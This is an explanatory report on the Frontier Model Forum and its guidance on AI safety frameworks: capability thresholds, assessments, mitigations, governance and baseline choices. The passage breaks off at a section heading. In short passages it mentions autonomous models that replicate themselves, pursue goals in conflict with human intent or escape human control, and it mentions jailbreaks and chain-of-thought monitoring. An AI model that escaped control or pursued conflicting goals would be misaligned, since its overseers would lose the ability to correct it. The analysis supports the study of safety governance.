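# The Frontier Model Forum's Guidance on AI Safety Frameworks

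## The Forum, its workstreams and what it publishes

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation in which six large AI developers work out common practices for managing the most severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six companies held the seats on its board in December 2025, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

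The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page lists three tasks: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. The Forum is mainly concerned with large-scale harm, above all from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and from advanced cyberattacks. Its guidance documents are part of the first task. For the second, it runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the founding companies and several philanthropies support. For the third, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

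The Forum is a small organisation funded by members' fees, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Under US tax law it is a 501(c)(6), the category for business leagues, though it says it does not lobby. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, leads it under a board of members' representatives, most of whom hold policy or governance posts at their companies. In 2024 the Forum also promised a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI field on its *Our mission* page, but the current version of the page does not mention one.

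To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must develop or deploy "frontier" models at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer somewhat behind the leader can still qualify. The Forum's *Membership* page also requires an applicant to publicly disclose guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, and to show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. The applicant must also take part in the Forum's workshops and help to fund its safety work for at least three years. The criteria do not require members to adopt the guidance the Forum publishes.

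### What a safety framework is

Most of that guidance concerns safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its models for severe risks and for responding when a model reaches a threshold. In later documents, the Forum calls this a "frontier AI framework".

An invented example shows how the parts connect. Suppose a developer's framework requires stronger protection for any model that enables people with only basic programming skills to break into a well-defended company network. This is a capability threshold, a specified ability that has consequences once a model reaches it. Before releasing a new model, the developer recruits forty people with basic programming skills and gives each of them two days to break into a replica of such a network. Twenty may use the model, and the other twenty have only a search engine and publicly available hacking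 tools. Those tools and the search engine are the baseline, the help people already have without the model. Researchers call this kind of comparison an uplift study.

The framework states in advance that a model has reached the threshold if people using it succeed at least twice as often as those without it. Two people break in without the model and nine with it, so the developer must add safeguards. It trains the model to refuse requests for help with intrusions, adds a filter that checks the model's answers, and reserves the unfiltered version for security professionals whose identity it has verified. Testers then spend two weeks trying to get past these measures. The head of security may sign the release only if they fail.

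METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines these policies by their purpose, which is to keep the risks of developing and deploying advanced models at an acceptable level. When the Frontier Model Forum introduced its technical reports in April 2025, it described frameworks more as a set of processes for identifying thresholds, assessing whether models are approaching them, applying proportionate safeguards and making sure that someone in the organisation is accountable. The difference matters because a developer could carry out all of these processes and still release a model whose remaining risk METR, or the public, would not accept.

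Frameworks became a formal promise in May 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they undertook to develop and publish frameworks of their own. As the Forum describes frameworks written in line with those commitments, a developer identifies the main risks, sets capability thresholds, tests whether its models have reached them, and adds safeguards where a model could otherwise enable serious harm. (In a brief of November 2024 the Forum had already set out what it thought a framework should contain.)

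By April 2025 twelve developers had published safety frameworks: the six Forum members, plus Cohere, G42, Magic, NAVER, NVIDIA and xAI. The Forum saw growing agreement on the broad structure of these documents but "significant variation" in how companies put them into practice. It argued that reducing this variation through shared methods would establish what counts as adequate safety practice and let outsiders compare companies' assurances. That aim is demanding because companies would have to measure the same things in the same way, and half of those with frameworks did not belong to the Forum.

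### Workstreams and the making of a document

The Forum divides its work into workstreams. The annual report of December 2025 lists four of them:

- **Frontier AI Frameworks** deals with how developers should write, apply and evaluate safety frameworks in general.
- **AI-Bio** deals with the danger that models make biological threats worse or create new ones.
- **AI-Cyber** deals with the use of models to attack computer systems, and also to defend them.
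- **AI Security** deals with models as targets, and so with protecting the systems on which developers train and run them.

By June 2026 the menu on the Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* page had a fifth entry, AI-Nuclear.

The frameworks workstream has the broadest scope. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page mentions standardised evaluation protocols, reporting requirements, metrics for capability assessments and methods for testing whether safeguards work. If the Forum produced all of these, a developer could take both a test and its pass mark directly from the Forum's publications.

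The Forum bases its documents mainly on what its members already do or are considering. In its April 2025 report on capability assessments, the Forum explained that the "developer practices" it describes are mainly those of its members, presented as a view of the field and not as any single company's method. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers the safeguards that members use or are researching, along with their known limitations. For its February 2026 report on cyber risk, the Forum relied on expert discussions among member firms.

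The Frontier Model Forum's publications draw on outside knowledge to different degrees. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* draws on the public literature and on safety experts from across the Forum. The biology workstream goes further, holding working-group meetings every two months with biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies. These meetings informed three of its briefs. The Forum reviews its papers before publication but does not say who has to agree to the text.

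The strength of this method is that the participants have run the tests and know which ones are impractical, and much of what they know is not in any published paper. Relying on their shared experience is also a weakness, because a document that records what six competitors have in common will tend to leave out points on which they differ and is unlikely to include a practice that none of them has tried. The titles are suitably cautious, with eight of the 18 issue briefs published by September 2026 using the word "preliminary", "early" or "emerging".

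The documents are also not binding. They are statements of shared understanding, and the Forum's stated role is to support the development of standards, which falls short of enforcing them. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum called itself the only industry-supported organisation dedicated to the safety of frontier models. Three of its members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, now seem to want a body with a stronger role. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, The Information reported in September 2026 that the three companies hoped to launch a separate self-regulatory body by early 2027. Their model is FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. The new body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have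 not said what enforcement powers it would have.

### The publications, 2023 to 2026

The Forum publishes its guidance mainly as issue briefs and technical reports. An issue brief is a short paper that proposes definitions or early practices on one question. The technical reports are longer and form a series, begun in April 2025, on putting safety frameworks into practice. In September 2026 the Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update, all listed by date in the table below. The page also listed five comments to US government bodies and one testimony to Congress.

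| Date | Type | Title |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Issue brief | What is Red Teaming? |
| May 2024 | Issue brief | Measuring Training Compute |
| July 2024 | Issue brief | Foundational Security Practices |
| July 2024 | Issue brief | Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations |
| November 2024 | Issue brief | Components of Safety Frameworks |
| November 2024 | Issue brief | AI for Cyber Defense |
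| December 2024 | Issue brief | Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations |
| December 2024 | Issue brief | Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations |
| February 2025 | Issue brief | Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks |
| March 2025 | Issue brief | Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations |
| April 2025 | Technical report | Frontier Capability Assessments |
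| May 2025 | Issue brief | Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds |
| June 2025 | Technical report | Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks |
| June 2025 | Technical report | Frontier Mitigations |
| July 2025 | Issue brief | Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations |
| August 2025 | Technical report | Third-Party Assessments |
| January 2026 | Issue brief | Chain of Thought Monitorability |
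| January 2026 | Research update | Frontier AI and Nuclear Security |
| February 2026 | Technical report | Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks |
| February 2026 | Issue brief | Adversarial Distillation |
| May 2026 | Issue brief | Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks |
| June 2026 | Issue brief | Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents |
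| July 2026 | Issue brief | Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks |
| July 2026 | Issue brief | Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools |

The Forum has since made at least one addition, a system for rating jailbreaks that it proposed in November 2026. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades them by the capability an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. The system is based on CVSS, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

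The early briefs mostly define terms and set out minimum practice. The first is about red-teaming, interactive testing in which people try to draw harmful behaviour from a model. The compute brief covers how to measure the computation used to train a model, a common proxy for its capability. The brief on foundational security gives a baseline account of how firms protect their systems. Of the eight briefs from 2023 and 2024, only the taxonomy of biological tests is about a single kind of misuse.

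In 2025 the Forum published four technical reports that covered the parts of a safety framework in general terms, while three of its four issue briefs that year dealt with biology. It had announced the subjects of the four reports in advance, and it published the last one in August.

The 2026 publications are narrower in subject. The cyber report applies the general series to one domain, and the research update is about nuclear security. Two briefs are about agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. One explains how to secure agents, and the other describes what could go wrong when they operate biological tools. The brief on chain of thought examines how far people can oversee a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The publications also cover adversarial distillation, which is training a rival model on another developer's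 outputs against that developer's wishes, and the May brief is about how companies should report and respond to incidents. This progression is reasonable, since general terms have to exist before anyone can apply them to a particular weapon or product. But no title on the list is marked as a second edition of an earlier brief, and the "preliminary" taxonomies of 2024 date from before developers had much experience with agents.

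### Four questions for each document

Two developers can make the same promise to act when a model gives "significant" help to an attacker and still treat the same model quite differently. How much a document settles depends partly on whether it specifies a number, a named test, a required action and who is responsible.

The number in the invented example above is the doubled success rate. Without it, the developer could decide for itself whether nine break-ins against two was a significant difference. The named test is the two-day trial on a replica network. If the framework didn't name a test, another developer could claim to have checked for the same ability with a multiple-choice quiz. The required action is to withhold the model until the safeguards hold. Without that requirement, the developer could announce that its model had reached the threshold and release it the same day. The person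 responsible is the head of security, who answers for the decision if it turns out badly.

A document can be useful even if the answer to all four questions is no, and sometimes no is the right answer. In its cyber report, the Forum treats the relation between test results and real-world risk as an open question, and until that is settled, an exact pass mark could give false confidence. A paper written for six companies also cannot easily name the officer who decides in each of them. These are reasons to leave such details to each developer's own framework. If that framework omits them too, the company must use its own judgement at the moment of release, when the commercial pressure to go ahead is likely to be strongest.

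## The 2024 brief on what a safety framework should contain

*Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief of 8 November 2024, was the Frontier Model Forum's first account of what a safety framework should contain. The Forum meant it as a starting point for companies that still had to write one. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, in France in February 2025, but METR knew of only three detailed ones so far, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The brief's five components are risk identification, thresholds, assessment, mitigation and governance. The Forum drew them from the Seoul commitments, members' published frameworks and expert input, and called the result a preliminary consensus among its members.

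For each component, the Forum distinguishes what a framework "should" contain from what it "may" contain. Footnotes match the components to the commitments in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), so signatories could see which commitment each part of their framework would fulfil. Of the eight commitments, I to V are about assessing and managing risk, VI is about accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII are about openness to outsiders. In several places, though, the Forum's wording is weaker than the commitment it cites.

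### Risk identification

A framework should identify and analyse the risks from advanced capabilities in CBRN weapons development and cyberattacks. It should also explain how the developer will keep its understanding of the risks accurate, for example through threat modelling, which means working out how a model could cause harm. The Forum ties this component to Commitment I, under which companies assess risks throughout a model's life.

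The Forum says other kinds of risk may emerge, such as those from systems with increasingly autonomous capabilities, but it saw no broad consensus on what these risks might or should be.

That was a cautious reading of its own members' documents. All three frameworks that METR compared that month covered autonomy in some form. OpenAI had a "critical" risk level for a model that could survive and replicate with minimal human instruction, and Google DeepMind had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. Anthropic had formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research. It had none for cyber operations, where it promised only to consult experts and run tests.

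The Forum had some grounds for its caution. Anthropic had just downgraded autonomous replication from a threshold to a "checkpoint" that leads to further testing, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first chosen required stronger safeguards. The companies agreed that autonomy could be dangerous but disagreed about when. Even so, a developer could follow the brief fully and still leave autonomy out of its framework.

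### Thresholds

The Forum calls capability thresholds current best practice and treats them as a proxy for risk. A framework should define clear thresholds at which a model's risks would merit stronger safeguards, and should state when those risks would be unacceptable without mitigation. It should explain the choice of thresholds and, "as appropriate", disclose how experts or governments contributed. It may instead define thresholds by the likelihood or severity of harm. This component corresponds to Commitment II.

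Signatories of Commitment II had agreed to monitor how close a model was to a threshold and to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. The Forum's brief includes neither requirement. Examples would have been especially useful because the thresholds of the time used vague terms. Anthropic's threshold for CBRN weapons, for instance, was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them. An example would have given outsiders some idea of how much help was significant.

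The Forum also softened the role of governments. In Commitment II, companies should define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. In the brief, they should disclose how they received such input, again as appropriate. (A footnote in the brief wrongly places the original sentence in Commitment I.)

### Assessment

A framework should describe how the developer will tell whether a model has met or passed a threshold, including its planned approach to evaluations. It should specify how often the developer will assess models and at what stages, for example during training or before deployment. The developer may also explain why it chose that schedule. The Forum links this component to Commitments I and II.

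The only numbers the Forum offers concern how often to assess risks. A developer might do so at "every 2x, 4x, or 6x increase in capabilities on relevant dimensions". The Forum does not choose among the three or say how to measure an increase in capabilities. If a model's score on a test rises from 40% to 80%, it is unclear whether its capability has doubled, and a model that starts at 60% could never double its score.

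The numbers match those in the three members' frameworks of the time. According to the excerpts in METR's comparison, OpenAI promised evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, Anthropic used a factor of four, and Google DeepMind aimed for a factor of six. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for gains from better algorithms. It is hard to estimate, but it is a quantity, so multiples of it make sense. The Forum kept the companies' multiples but applied them to "capabilities", perhaps because Anthropic had used its factor of four to define when a model was "notably more performant" on automated tests.

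The choice of multiple affects how many rounds of assessment a developer runs. If a developer increased effective compute 64-fold over several models, a 2x rule would require six rounds, a 4x rule three and a 6x rule two. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had time limits, of six and three months respectively, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better prompting that need no large new training run. The Forum does not mention a time interval.

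METR's list of common elements includes eliciting a model's full abilities during testing, which all three companies intended to do, for example by using versions that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Without this step, a test can understate what a model could do for a determined attacker. The summary table in the Forum's brief refers to assessing capabilities "pre-mitigation", meaning before safeguards are in place, but the Forum does not ask companies to commit to a serious effort at elicitation in their frameworks.

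Firms "should also consider committing to" sharing information about their assessments, as appropriate, which is much weaker than a duty to publish the results. Under Commitment VII, companies had already agreed to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their promises, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree.

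### Mitigation and the commitment to pause

A framework should describe the safeguards the developer plans to apply at each threshold, in as much detail as possible without weakening them. These include security measures against theft of the model and measures against misuse after deployment. The framework should also explain how the developer will keep checking that its safeguards are adequate. The Forum links these elements to Commitments III, IV and V.

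The most important passage in the brief covers what happens if the safeguards are not good enough. The Forum words it in two ways, both weaker than the Seoul text.

| Source | What the developer commits to | When |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment IV | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | In the extreme, if mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds |
| Main text of the brief | "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" | If a model is above a threshold and the firm has not developed effective safeguards |
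| Summary table of the brief | "pause development or deployment to the public" | If risks remain too high after mitigation |

Suppose a model passes a cyber threshold and testers keep defeating its filters, whatever the developer tries. Under Commitment IV, the developer must stop work on the model and must not release it. The table in the brief puts "or" between development and release, so the developer could cancel the public release and keep training. The main text covers both, but it gives restriction only as an example of appropriate action, and a company could argue that limiting the model to selected customers was enough. Neither version clearly prevents the company's own staff from using the model. Internal use is risky if the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are poorly protected. METR's comparison points out that further training can be unsafe for the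 same reason, since a thief would get a more capable model.

The Frontier Model Forum says that all existing frameworks contained a commitment of this kind, which is true only if "appropriate action" is read broadly. OpenAI's rule was the firmest. It would deploy only models whose risk after mitigation was "medium" or lower, and develop further only those at "high" or lower. Anthropic would first try interim measures. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or, for security problems, delete the weights. It would also pause training comparable models until it met its security standard. Google DeepMind said it would put deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols" such as more precise early-warning tests.

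The brief's wording is probably loose because it had to cover all three. An accurate description of OpenAI's rule would not have fitted Google DeepMind's. But the brief was also meant for companies writing their first framework, and they could adopt the most lenient version and still comply with it.

A framework also does not have to say how a pause would end. It "may" include criteria for deciding that a model no longer poses unacceptable risk and that training or deployment can continue. If it doesn't, the people who want to resume work also decide what counts as safe enough, after the delay has begun to cost money.

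When the Frontier Model Forum introduced its technical reports in April 2025, it listed the same five components in shorter form. The description of mitigation no longer mentioned a pause, though the description of thresholds still referred to capabilities that trigger "enhanced safeguards or development constraints".

### Governance

The wording is weakest on governance, which the Forum matches to Commitments VI, VII and VIII. A framework "may" list the company's measures for making sure its staff comply, to the extent feasible and if other documents do not already cover them. It should specify internal and external oversight, as appropriate, and a process for updates. It may describe any special approvals that changes require. Firms should consider noting when they will make important revisions public. The summary table is somewhat firmer because it lists internal compliance measures without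 the "may".

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' text is more specific than the brief. In Commitment VI, companies agreed to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for carrying out their promises, which has no equivalent in the brief. In Commitment VIII, they agreed to explain how outsiders, if any, take part in assessing their models' risks, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it. The Forum quotes this in a footnote, but in the main text it asks only how outsiders were involved in developing the framework. A company could answer that fully by naming the experts who commented on a draft, without saying whether anyone checks what it does afterwards.

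### What the brief settles

The brief therefore settles little on the four questions. The only numbers it gives are three alternative multiples, without a usable unit. It specifies no test, though it refers readers to the Forum's July 2024 brief on evaluations. It includes an action, in the two versions quoted above, but doesn't make anyone responsible for taking it.

The Forum said it kept the brief general because only a handful of firms had published frameworks, few research organisations had written about them until recently, and researchers were still studying the choice between capability and risk thresholds. It also acknowledged that other approaches might emerge that met the Seoul commitments equally well.

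This is a good reason for leaving out pass marks and named tests. Models were improving quickly, and a benchmark chosen in November 2024 might soon have become so easy that it could not distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. It is a much weaker reason for leaving out the person responsible, because a company does not need better science to decide who signs a release. Two of the three existing frameworks already assigned this responsibility. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, which its board could overrule. The Forum could have asked every framework to name its decision-maker without telling any company whom to choose.

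### The follow-up briefs

The Forum presented the brief as the first step in a longer programme. It said that future briefs would compare capability, compute and quantitative risk thresholds, examine the timing and frequency of assessments, and cover governance and transparency in more detail. It added that the briefs on governance might describe how companies ensure that they follow their own frameworks, how third parties could check this, and how to write model cards (summaries of a model's abilities and test results) and other safety documents.

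| Subject | What the Forum had published by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kinds of threshold | An issue brief in February 2025 and a technical report in June 2025 |
| Timing and frequency of assessments | No separate brief; a section of the April 2025 technical report |
| Internal compliance | No separate brief; related advice in the same April 2025 report |
| Outside checks on adherence | A technical report on third-party assessments in August 2025, which covers part of the subject |
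| Model cards and other documents | No general brief; one on reporting biological evaluations in March 2025 |

The Frontier Model Forum's comparison of thresholds, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), came first. It is dated 7 February 2025, only days before the summit in France, so it was too late to be of much use to companies whose frameworks were due there.

The Frontier Model Forum's longer paper, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), discusses timing, including how the need for testing varies with the type of capability, the planned increase in a model's size and how easily a developer could reverse a deployment. It also recommends separating the teams that assess a model from those that develop it, and making clear who is accountable for decisions based on the results. This partly fills the gap on responsibility, but the advice is about running assessments and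 does not explain how a company would find out that it had broken its own framework, or what should happen next.

The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report describes how an outside assessor can confirm that a developer's evaluations match its internal requirements and that the evidence supports its conclusions. It excludes broader auditing and assessments of regulatory compliance. An assessor following it might confirm that a cyber test was sound without checking whether the company withheld the model when its framework required it to.

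Internal compliance is the clearest omission. No title on the Frontier Model Forum's publication list in September 2026 is about it. A month earlier, the Forum's page on the frameworks workstream still listed the timing of assessments and "specific governance and transparency mechanisms" as subjects that its publications "may include".

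## The 2025 papers on where to set thresholds

In 2024 the Forum asked developers to set thresholds but let them choose the kind. It published two papers on that choice in 2025. The first, an issue brief of 7 February, compares the kinds of threshold available. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, a technical report of 18 June, surveys the risks that members' frameworks cover and how the companies set a threshold for each.

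In the February brief, the Frontier Model Forum gives two main reasons for setting thresholds before a model exists. Defences against weapons and cyberattacks can take a long time to prepare, and a company without preset thresholds would have to weigh each model's benefits against its risks case by case.

### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, but it only roughly predicts what the model will be able to do. Better algorithms can give a small model dangerous abilities, and evaluators who look only at large models may spend their time on harmless ones. The Forum therefore recommends using compute only as a first filter for choosing which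 models to examine more closely.

The Forum's example of a capability threshold is the ability to give clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Developers can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk, and an ability is more directly related to harm than the amount of computation is. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

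A risk threshold limits the harm itself, usually by combining its likelihood with its size. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The Forum accepts that such limits are the most directly linked to what society cares about, but considers them hard to apply to AI because AI developers lack the long records of well-understood failures that aviation regulators have. Someone would also have to decide how much harm is tolerable, a decision the Forum thinks should involve many parties.

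The brief also covers outcome-based thresholds, which Meta had introduced four days earlier. A developer using this approach lists outcomes it will not tolerate, describes scenarios that lead to them, and tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. The scenarios should stay relevant as models gain new capabilities.

The Forum concluded that capability thresholds were an "effective compromise" between compute thresholds and risk thresholds, and noted that they were already the most common kind. It left open how a developer should decide that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and how to use several kinds of threshold together.

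### Which risks belong in a framework

Companies deal with most of the risks of AI through their ordinary policies. In June, the Frontier Model Forum argued that safety frameworks are especially useful for risks with four features:

- The model adds to the danger, and is more than an equally effective alternative to tools such as search engines.
- The harm could be severe and widespread, which the Forum illustrates with economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
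- There is a credible path from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- The harm could be immediate or irreversible, so developers might have no time to respond once it began.

These features limit which risks qualify, but two developers could still apply them differently. The Forum acknowledges that developers have no common figure for severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, which defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that caused $50 billion in damage and injured nobody would fit the Forum's description of severe harm but fall below OpenAI's threshold.

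The last feature tends to exclude harm that builds up slowly. A minority of frameworks still cover one such harm, large-scale unlawful discrimination, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that thresholds based on capabilities are a poor fit for such risks, because testing what a model can do may not reveal a threat to people's fundamental rights.

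The Forum saw consensus emerging on three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The third was a change from November 2024, when the Forum had found no broad agreement on risks beyond the first two. It now said that an autonomous system might pursue objectives that conflict with what people intend, or might improve itself so quickly, for instance by automating AI research, that governance could not keep up.

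The list overstates the consensus. The Forum reported that each member's framework covered at least two of the three domains, so a member could leave out autonomy and still fit the description. The Forum also said that autonomy had no historical precedent and no established method of assessment, and proposed no threshold for it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) records a two-day workshop at which 20 participants from industry, universities, civil society and government did reach general agreement on two thresholds for autonomous AI research. Agreement was easier for them than for six companies that would have to follow any thresholds they agreed on.

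### From threat scenario to threshold

The June report's central term is "enabling capability", meaning an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without additional safeguards. When a model reaches an enabling capability threshold, the developer should examine it more rigorously and may need to protect it better, though the model will not necessarily cause harm.

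Developers find these abilities through threat modelling. Analysts can work backwards from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, or forwards from what models can do. The Forum recommends combining the two. The analysts then study the most serious possibilities using forecasts, expert surveys, tabletop exercises and historical comparisons. They narrow each scenario until it specifies the attacker, the tasks the attacker must complete, the model abilities that would help and any other tools the attacker needs.

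Suppose the catastrophe is a week-long blackout across a large region, and the attackers are a criminal gang with ordinary hacking skills. The gang has to enter the grid operator's network, stay hidden, work out how the control equipment operates and disrupt it. It can already do the first two tasks, or pay someone else to do them. But it has no specialist in control equipment and is unlikely to recruit one. The enabling capability is therefore expertise in control equipment, and the threshold belongs where a model could replace the specialist. A model that only wrote more convincing phishing emails would fall below the threshold, because the gang could get into the network without it.

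The Forum describes in some detail how to narrow scenarios but says little about the final step, turning a list of tasks into a level of skill. It cites Meta's example of "PhD level proficiency in biology", but a tester would still have to decide which tasks a biologist with a PhD can do and how many of them a model must complete.

Once a model has crossed an enabling capability threshold, it has to meet a second standard, which the Forum calls an acceptable training or deployment threshold. This standard is based on the risk that remains after the developer has added safeguards. That risk depends on the model's abilities, how well the safeguards are likely to work and how well society could withstand an attack. It can also depend on the form of release. In the blackout example, a developer might reasonably offer the model to vetted grid engineers but refuse to publish its weights.

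In February the Forum presented capability and risk thresholds as alternatives. The June report puts them in sequence, which partly answers how to use them together. A capability triggers the process, and the developer then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough for the model to go ahead. This second threshold is in effect a risk threshold without a number, so the decision to release a model depends on the vaguer of the two. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms.

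### The baseline problem

A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if every library has a book on the subject. Developers therefore usually assess marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk at a baseline. The result depends heavily on what the baseline includes.

In the earlier example, an invented developer's model helped nine out of twenty beginners break into a replica network. The developer's framework requires safeguards if people using the model succeed at least twice as often as a comparison group. In the table below, only the tools available to the comparison group change.

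| What the comparison group may use | Break-ins out of 20 | Success rate with the new model, relative to this group | Threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine and public hacking tools | 2 | 4.5 times | Yes |
| The same, plus the best models of 2023 | 3 | 3 times | Yes |
| The same, plus the developer's previous model | 5 | 1.8 times | No |
| The same, plus a rival's model already on sale | 6 | 1.5 times | No |

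The Frontier Model Forum contrasts two approaches. Under a static historical standard, the developer fixes the acceptable risk as of a certain date and never adjusts it. This gives everyone a clear benchmark, but it could hold back a careful company while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and it doesn't account for changes in the threat unrelated to AI. Under what the Forum calls a marginal risk assessment, the developer considers only the risk its model adds to what is currently available. This accounts for changes in the world, but it can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one.

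The Forum's labels are slightly confusing, since a comparison with 2023 also measures marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses clearer terms. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only 2023 technology, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

The same test can easily lead to risk creep, for example if five companies release models one after another and each compares its own with the best model already on the market.

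| Release | Break-ins out of 20 | Relative to the best model on sale | Relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no AI) | 2 | – | – |
| First | 3 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Second | 5 | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| Third | 8 | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| Fourth | 12 | 1.5 times | 6 times |
| Fifth | 18 | 1.5 times | 9 times |

No release doubles the success rate of the one before, so none of the companies has to add safeguards. Beginners meanwhile go from failing nine times in ten to succeeding nine times in ten. With a fixed baseline of no AI, the second release would already have reached the threshold. (The first model has no AI competitor, so its baseline is the same in both columns.)

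The table also shows a weakness of using ratios. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The first and fifth releases both multiply successful break-ins by 1.5, but the first adds one and the fifth adds six. A limit of five additional break-ins would have stopped the fifth model, but only after the fourth, with which 12 beginners in 20 succeed, was already on sale.

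The Forum's members had not agreed on a baseline by June 2025. Anthropic measured its models against a fixed 2023 baseline before safeguards. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft used tools available at the time of the assessment, which for Meta and Microsoft explicitly included some other AI models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also had clauses under which they might relax safeguards if rivals did not apply similar ones. OpenAI's clause had the most conditions. The company would have to confirm the facts rigorously, find no meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

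A sensible argument for such clauses is that if a dangerous model is already on sale without filters, adding filters to a second model may have large downsides and protect hardly anyone. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) shows that before relying on this argument, a company would need to establish that the rival's model had crossed a threshold, that the rival's safeguards were weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own would not raise the total risk.

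For deliberate misuse, total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and consider the third unlikely. Accidents tend to become more frequent as more people use poorly protected models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second could roughly double the chance that one escapes. These clauses could therefore let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone, but the argument is mostly theoretical. Williams and colleagues cite no company that has lowered its safeguards under one of the clauses.

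In June the Forum called the baseline an open question that would benefit from a common approach. It suggested that developers could keep their standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to do the same. This would keep a company from falling behind its rivals, but it wouldn't prevent risk creep, because the commitment would weaken whenever the industry's baseline did.

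Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how hard it is for one company to keep to a fixed standard on its own. Anthropic says its earlier policy committed it to bring the absolute risk of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, though that policy also contained the clause on rivals. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. A footnote still gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic can therefore still measure against a fixed baseline, but part of its response depends on what its competitors do.

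### Capability thresholds or limits on risk

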